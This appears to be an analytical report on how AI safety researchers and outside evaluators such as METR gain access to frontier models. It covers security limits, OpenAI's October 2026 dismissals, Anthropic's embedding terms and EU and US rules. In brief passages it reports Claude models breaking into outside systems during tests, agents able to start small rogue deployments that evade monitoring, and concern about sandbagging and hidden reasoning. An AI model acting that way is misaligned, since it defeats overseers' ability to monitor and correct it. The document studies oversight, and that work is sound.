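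They acknowledge that this would interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, and they leave each organisation to decide whether the protection is worth it. They add that a developer could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. That combination seems well suited to safety research, because few safety researchers need to take a copy of the weights but many need to know how the model works.

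Architecture is the hardest case. Some designs make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, so a researcher who wants to preserve readable reasoning has to learn about a new design early, ideally before the company spends heavily on training it. But an unreleased design is also what a competitor would most like to know, so under strict compartmentalisation the fewest people would have access to it. Unless the developer accepts monitoring work as a reason for access, its monitoring experts would learn about the design too late to change much.

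### Why security teams want tighter control

OpenAI's security staff have a strong case for restricting internal access, given the company's recent history. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes a single code repository where anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. The shared repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

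The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then reached internal systems through them, including the shared repository. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' travel to Saudi Arabia. Need-to-know limits on that tool might have kept those documents from him, and OpenAI could have spotted his searches in query logs.

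These are good reasons for tighter control, but they don't show that safety researchers are a particular risk. The shared repository was open to everyone who could read the code, whatever they worked on. The Indian Express also reports concern that more security would slow development, so product and research teams also push to relax the rules.

### Designs that would serve both sides

For interpretability research, a developer could approve a tool once instead of every experiment. The security team would test and sign a program that performs a fixed list of operations on activations, much as the public NDIF service does. Researchers could then combine those operations freely inside the cluster and export only small results. Any operation not on the list would still need a review, so the list would have to grow as methods changed.

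Incident reviewers need to see logs quickly. Hospitals often use "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a restricted record in an emergency and justify it afterwards. A developer could similarly give a reviewer immediate access to any log connected with a serious alert, record every file the reviewer opens, and have a second person check that record the next day. The permission should then expire, because old permissions are a risk to the people who hold them as well as to the company, as one of the dismissals described below shows.

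Staff who work with outside evaluators also need an approved way to talk to them. A shared channel with saved messages would help the security team investigate a suspected leak, and an employee accused by the company could use the messages as evidence.

### Whether the circle is shrinking

Some safety researchers worry that access will narrow as models improve. They argue that thieves will have more reason to steal a more capable model, so its developer will move to a higher security level, which allows fewer people access. They expect the developer to give the remaining places to staff who improve the model, leaving the company's own safety researchers with almost as little access as those outside the company.

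There is decent evidence for the first two steps. RAND's advice amounts to giving fewer people access. The speaker in *Security* said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, but expected developers to confine the weights to data centres. OpenAI has also restricted individual models. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that the company had released to a limited group of employees. OpenAI paused access after new kinds of failure appeared and later restored limited access, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. It also cut off its own researchers from the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

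Little evidence supports the third step. In both cases OpenAI restricted a model because it had misbehaved, and nothing published suggests that safety staff lost access while other teams kept it. The July case could support the opposite conclusion. Monitored use inside the company exposed failures that the standard tests had missed, which is a reason to put safety researchers among the first users of a restricted model. A count of the people with access to each model, broken down by team, would do much to settle the question, but no developer appears to publish one.

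### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The clearest conflict so far has been over information about models. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, which Wang co-authored. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

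The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what came before. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni helped write a similar one inside OpenAI. He says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets before sharing it. METR contracted Greenblatt to work on the Hugging Face transcripts, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

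On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages with Greenblatt to disappear. The dismissals followed about a week later. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and all three deny sharing confidential information with any outsider.

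OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI refers to "a significant breach of trust" that it says went beyond what the researchers had described, and denies that raising safety concerns played any part in the firings. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

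Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told it was because she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman then said the access itself wasn't a problem, which leaves the case against Wang especially unclear.

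The timing fits both accounts. Balesni and Korbak had argued for readable reasoning for months without losing their jobs, and the investigation began only after a press leak, which supports OpenAI's account. But a leak investigation will naturally focus on the people who talk most to outsiders, and talking to outsiders may be part of a safety researcher's job. The dispute is hard to resolve because the messages disappeared, so neither side can show whether they contained secrets. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. No independent finding has become public.

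The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR suggests that it has not yet done so, although thezvi reports that all three see the new arrangements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking to outside groups. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that some had already said they were afraid to, but the only evidence for this comes from the three researchers.

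OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in 2024 that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two such disputes in three years suggest that staff and management disagree about what employees may show outsiders. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules.

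### What whistleblower law covers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, so they help little when an employee is worried about a model design that breaks no law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives broader protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

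An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. If the three researchers worked in California, their warnings to OpenAI's managers would be more likely to be protected than anything they sent to Greenblatt, though they would still have to show that the danger was specific and substantial enough. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would then have to produce the details it has so far kept private.

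Other employees are taking similar complaints to court. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a California lawsuit in which an engineer alleges that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its Grok chatbot, including safety and discriminatory bias. A lawsuit can take years, and even an employee who wins may have spent that time without access to the models.

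## Outside evaluators working inside a developer

A safety researcher on a developer's staff loses access if the developer dismisses them. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation, so the developer can't fire them over an unwelcome finding. It can still end the agreement, withhold information or demand cuts to a report. The evaluator's independence therefore depends largely on the terms of the arrangement. The best-documented terms are those between Anthropic and METR, which followed a year of more limited reviews.

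### From reviewing reports to examining data

METR's early reviews worked much like peer review. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models posed little risk of some kind, and METR assessed the argument using some non-public evidence. For a pilot review published in October 2025, METR received an unredacted report on sabotage risk (roughly, the risk that a model secretly works against the people using it), written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, from which it could learn where people inside the company had doubts. METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

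In March 2026 METR assessed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) calls the evidence generally clear but suggests more analysis in places. Two months later, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, concluding that it did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. The claim could still be true, but METR would have needed much more of the underlying data to find out.

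METR got closer to such data in its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

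METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report, although each saw a draft a week before publication. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

But the companies could still leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Silent withdrawal can make a joint report misleadingly reassuring. Suppose four companies take part, each has a 20% chance of an embarrassing result, and any company with such a result leaves. The chance that at least one has an embarrassing result is

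1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

and yet readers would never see one. These numbers are invented, and there's no sign that any company left the pilot, but readers would have had no way of knowing if one had.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that the need for good working relationships affected some decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

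### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to its internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying this access is on a par with what its own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

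Permission to talk to staff could prove as valuable as the tools. The Hugging Face investigators had only a few days at OpenAI, whereas an evaluator who works in the building can ask a follow-up question the next morning and may hear about a problem that nobody thought to write down.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. The lack of a veto supports Boero's (2026) headline claim, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators, but redactions alone can remove much of a report's value.

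METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Reuters gives the terms of each:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

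The public benefits most when evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval. If a review that needs approval never appears, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic blocked it or the evaluator didn't finish it. Employee-like access makes evaluators more likely to find something worth publishing.

The day before the announcement, METR had set out its own proposals for assessments. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may be less candid with a manager in the room, and timely publication matters because a risk report is less useful once the model's successor is in use.

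### Activations and the architecture exclusion

It isn't clear from the public terms whether METR's team can read a model's activations. The team has the same access as the risk assessment teams, which suggests that it can if they do. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview relied on activations for much of its evidence about intent, but a separate interpretability team may run such experiments, and METR's published work at Anthropic this autumn drew on documents, measurements and interviews. OpenAI's November agreements are more explicit, assigning the analysis of model internals to Goodfire.

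The ban on sharing architecture wouldn't necessarily rule out this work, even though raw activations give away a model's width and number of layers. A server could hide both. It could label its reading points "early", "middle" and "late", and multiply each activation h by a fixed secret matrix R that has fewer rows than h has numbers:

y = R·h

The evaluator would see only y, whose length the developer chose. A probe trained on y with weights w would also be a probe on the original activation h, because w·y = (Rᵀw)·h. For steering, the evaluator could send a direction u, and the server would add αRᵀu to h. Because y is shorter than h, it would lose some information, so a probe might be less accurate. The evaluator also couldn't trace a behaviour through particular attention heads or sub-networks, since that requires knowing how the parts fit together.

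The exclusion is a bigger problem when the architecture itself creates a risk. If Anthropic adopted a looped design like OpenAI's Astra, METR could measure a decline in how much the model's written reasoning revealed. But without knowing about the design, METR would struggle to explain the decline or judge whether the next model would be worse.

Early reports differed on how fully Anthropic withholds architecture details from METR. Reuters' later story describes architecture as off limits, while an earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic could redact. It would be much better if METR could see the details but not publish them, because it could at least consider them in its judgement. But the wording Infobae quotes, about what staff may share, supports the stricter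 reading.

### What the access has produced

METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement. All three came from earlier agreements, not from embedding.

The 20 October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August risk report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

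The other two, both published on 5 November, came from a much deeper investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic employees. They also saw figures on the stages of training and the computing power each used, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up.

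METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. METR's team had some disagreements, and its range was wide. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with AI assistance probably responsible for most of the increase.

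Access to unreleased models seems to have mattered here. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump, but that the internal models' scores make this argument hard to maintain. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

METR used the same data to check Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. In May METR had found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Six months later it had enough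 data to accept one of the company's conclusions and question another. This is good evidence for deeper access, though more to internal measurements and documents than to activations.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

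Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" and increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, because a description of how to speed up AI research is useful to anyone doing it. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider can't tell how much the safety and commercial reasons each contributed to a particular redaction.

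McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedding. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms allow redactions only in predefined categories. Evidence about what speeds up research doesn't obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or architecture. But Anthropic described compute and training information as commercially sensitive in the same announcement, so it may expect to withhold similar evidence again. In late November, the newest entry in METR's *Updates* was the review of 5 November, so the narrower redaction rules had apparently not yet been tested publicly.

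Having to give an outside evaluator a complete set of records helped Anthropic find an incident that its own search had missed. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

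### Faculty, SecureBio and OpenAI

Anthropic's first announced embedding partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes work that includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. When they announced the partnership, they were still working out how it would operate, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

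SecureBio is in the lowest tier. After a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. A limited start is reasonable for a subject in which a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But the approval requirement is stricter than that danger justifies, because a right to redact hazardous details would be enough. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

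OpenAI's November agreement with METR, which covers one large training run, is narrower than general access to a company's tools and staff. It might still be better for studying how a behaviour develops during training, if the records are complete. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot but don't appear to have announced a comparable arrangement for embedding evaluators.

### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

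Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of its talks by 8 October, and it announced the METR terms a week later.

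Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

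These replies are compatible with most of what Reuters reported. A company can leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged and still remove the evidence for them, as happened with METR's November assessment. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much control such a clause gives the developer depends on what counts as confidential. If all non-public information does, the clause can cover nearly all the evidence an embedded evaluator collects.

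The companies' main worry is that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but observation would conflict with METR's request for private interviews. An employee who thinks a safety problem is being ignored may not want to explain it in front of a company observer, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

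In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. The last is the hardest to put in a contract, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to renew the agreement, and the evaluator may never learn why. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

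A fixed term of access would help. If the developer couldn't end it early without giving a public reason, the evaluator could publish a critical report in the first month and still have the rest of the term to follow up.

### Money and qualified people

Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer than most to meeting them. It doesn't accept payment for risk assessments and relies on donations, including about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months before mid-August 2026. But it accepts free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

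METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which donations can't buy. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and whether a company was involved in each. METR did only three without a company's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download and study those models, but METR can evaluate Claude or GPT before release only if the developer invites it.

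Faculty's position is more awkward, because Anthropic pays for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in keeping their trust in these models. If developers paid into a common fund, a developer couldn't punish one evaluator by cutting its fee. It could still refuse that evaluator access, unless someone else also assigned evaluators to developers.

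Few people can do the work. An evaluator needs to understand training and testing well enough to notice when a result is misleading, and developers pay high salaries for the same skills. One METR employee carried out the three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring, and one person each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. If each of the four developers in METR's pilot took six embedded evaluators and barred them from working elsewhere, they would need 24 people. The exclusivity rule would also prevent any one evaluator from comparing two companies' practices at first hand.

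METR's side argued in earlier discussions that developers' reluctance to share access and information limited evaluation more than METR's own capacity did. As developers share more, evaluators' capacity may become the tighter limit, which is a good reason for Anthropic and Accenture to spend money on it now.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedding to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to detect risks before they affect the public. The working arrangements are similar. In both cases an outsider sits in the building, reads internal records and talks to staff throughout the year. The legal position is very different, as a comparison with American examiners shows:

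| Question | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The regulator | Anthropic |
| What gives them access? | Law | An agreement, with exclusions |
| Can their organisation order changes? | Yes | No |
| Who hears the findings? | Mainly the bank and the regulator | The public, apart from redactions |
| Who pays? | Often the banks, through fees to the regulator | METR's donors |

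METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners. Their findings are normally confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on them. But METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and publicity is the main pressure it can apply. Redactions therefore hurt METR more than secrecy hurts a bank examiner, who can get a problem fixed without making it public.

An examiner can be independent even if the organisation it examines pays for the work. Banks pay fees for their examinations, but a bank can't choose another examiner or stop paying when it dislikes a finding. Anthropic could probably do more for Faculty's independence by giving up control over the contract than by finding someone else to pay for it.

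The small number of evaluators is the other weak point. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the analogy with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He thinks six people will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is far more positive in the same article and hopes such access becomes standard.

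Anthropic's search for further incidents gives an idea of the volume. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If six people spent one minute on each and worked eight hours a day, they would need

9,200,000 ÷ (6 × 60 × 8) ≈ 3,194 working days

or nearly 13 years. Anthropic used Claude for this review, and METR would have to use AI as well. But METR can choose what to examine in detail, and it can test whether an automated search misses things, much as the Hugging Face investigators did when they matched random messages to transcripts. Six people can do that well. They can't check everything, so METR's reports need to state which parts of the company the team never looked at.

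## What laws require and which rule should decide who gets access

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. In the European Union, a regulator has been able to demand access as deep as an employee's since August 2026, without being invited. American law mostly requires developers to provide documents and incident reports. None of these laws gives independent researchers a right to read a model's activations, so evaluators still have to negotiate for access. They disagree with developers, and sometimes with one another, about which rule should decide what they can see.

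### The European Commission's own powers

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model on two grounds. The office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states. The Commission may then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

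That wording left much unspecified, since source code reveals little about a model's behaviour without the weights. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that a request can cover the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The list doesn't name activations, but the quoted phrase seems to describe reading and steering them. A request can also cover every level of access that the provider gives its employees.

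The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed and capacity, so a provider can't comply by offering an interface too slow to use. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This protects the test questions but removes one of the usual defences against theft while outsiders may be working with the weights, so the evaluators' own security matters much more.

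Outside experts can do the work on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all tested models by agreement with developers, so the most experienced experts would probably have the most to declare. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

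Providers that refuse access face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU AI Act caps these at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

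These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a demand for model access or a fine since then. The procedure takes time. Before anybody runs a test, the AI Office may request information, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, consult the board and issue a decision with a deadline. The process would probably reach most models after their release. Only the Commission can start it. A university group that suspects a problem can tell the AI Office, but can't use Article 92 to get access for itself.

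### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

Testing before release falls mainly under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers evaluators the provider chooses. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act.

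Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what evaluators should get. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, evaluation teams should have adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. They should also receive the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering support.

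Readers of the Code disagree about whether this list covers external evaluators. Apollo Research describes it as the standard for in-house evaluators. Charnock and colleagues write that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without defining the term. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reads the list as covering external evaluators too. The text supports this reading, because under Appendix 3.5 external evaluators are to receive "adequate access, information, time, and other resources (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)", which applies the whole list to them.

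The words "as appropriate" limit this requirement. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and specifies that "including" introduces a minimum. Together, these definitions mean that a signatory must provide activations only when a test needs them. The signatory is the first to judge whether a test does, and the appendices contain no appeal procedure for an evaluator who disagrees. However, an evaluator looking for sandbagging has an unusually good argument for access, because Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of deception during tests and names sandbagging as an example.

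Under the Code, evaluators should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods, rather than as a fixed minimum. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change enough over such a long period that the evaluators' version differs from the one the developer releases.

A signatory can go without an external evaluation if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A call of that length followed by the standard testing period, also 20 business days, would take eight working weeks, so a company that starts looking a month before release has started too late.

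A signatory can also skip the external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, allowing for small errors. The signatory must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially risen.

Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk they are testing, have security protocols, and agree to protect any confidential information they see. A doctorate, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test can indicate expertise. Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. Anyone who might be able to read unreleased weights also needs a background check. A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators'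 test runs without express permission. A good university group could easily meet the expertise requirement but still struggle with the security one.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks, but the act doesn't require them to give anyone access to a model's internals.

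California's act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The Hugging Face break-in led to the year's most detailed outside investigation, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that it did not trigger this duty. The definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test.

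New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, might go further. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name, and Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of proposed audit requirements for frontier developers. Even if it passes, an audit requirement can leave open how much access the auditor gets to the model's internals.

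The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, leaves the same question open. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

The US government could also make access a condition of its AI contracts. Apollo Research suggests writing access standards into the evaluation frameworks for AI purchases under the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. This might be easier than passing a new law, but it would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, and perhaps only to the products they sell to it.

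### Parity with the developer's own team

Apollo Research set out the rule of access parity in a May 2026 post written with AVERI. The reasoning is that if a developer's staff needed a tool to test a model properly, an outsider checking their work presumably needs it too. Under this rule, if internal evaluators relied on some form of access, external evaluators should get "functionally equivalent access unless the AI company can demonstrate this is unnecessary". The company can also offer an alternative that allows equally good tests.

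Putting the burden of proof on the developer is useful because an evaluator usually can't explain exactly why it needs a tool it has never seen, whereas the developer knows what its own team did with it. Requiring "functionally equivalent" access also gives the developer some flexibility in how to provide it, such as running an evaluator's probe on the developer's own server without exporting any activations.

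Apollo Research adds a fixed minimum of access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with reduced mitigations, relevant tools and intermediate activations. If the developer steers a model to reduce its evaluation awareness during internal tests, outsiders should be able to do the same.

It also wants developers to grant access to activations by default wherever someone can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, "including where verbalized evaluation awareness rates appear low". That condition is very easy to meet, because it allows suspicion whether or not a model mentions being tested. There is some logic to this, given the evidence that models can recognise a test without writing so, but in practice the condition would cover nearly every frontier model. It would be simpler to call it a general right to activations. Apollo Research would be among the evaluators to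 benefit.

### Levels that rise with the model's risk

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels instead, each including everything in the level below. They believe the levels correspond to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate", which are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

| Level | When it might fit | What the evaluator can do with the model | Time |
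|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Query it before release, sample checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read chains of thought, turn filters on and off | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | A significant jump in capabilities | Also fine-tune it on any data, change the sampling method, see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | At least 20 business days |
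| AL3 | A step change in capabilities, a release decision that depends on the results, or secure tools that make deep access practical | Also read and change activations, gradients and logits, fine-tune with a custom loss, test the filters separately | More than 20 business days |

The levels also cover information about the developer's own tests, from bare assertions at AL1 to full reports and transcripts at AL3.

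Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today. In January 2026 they described AL3 as experimental because, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Even AL1 would improve on much of current practice because it would give evaluators more time.

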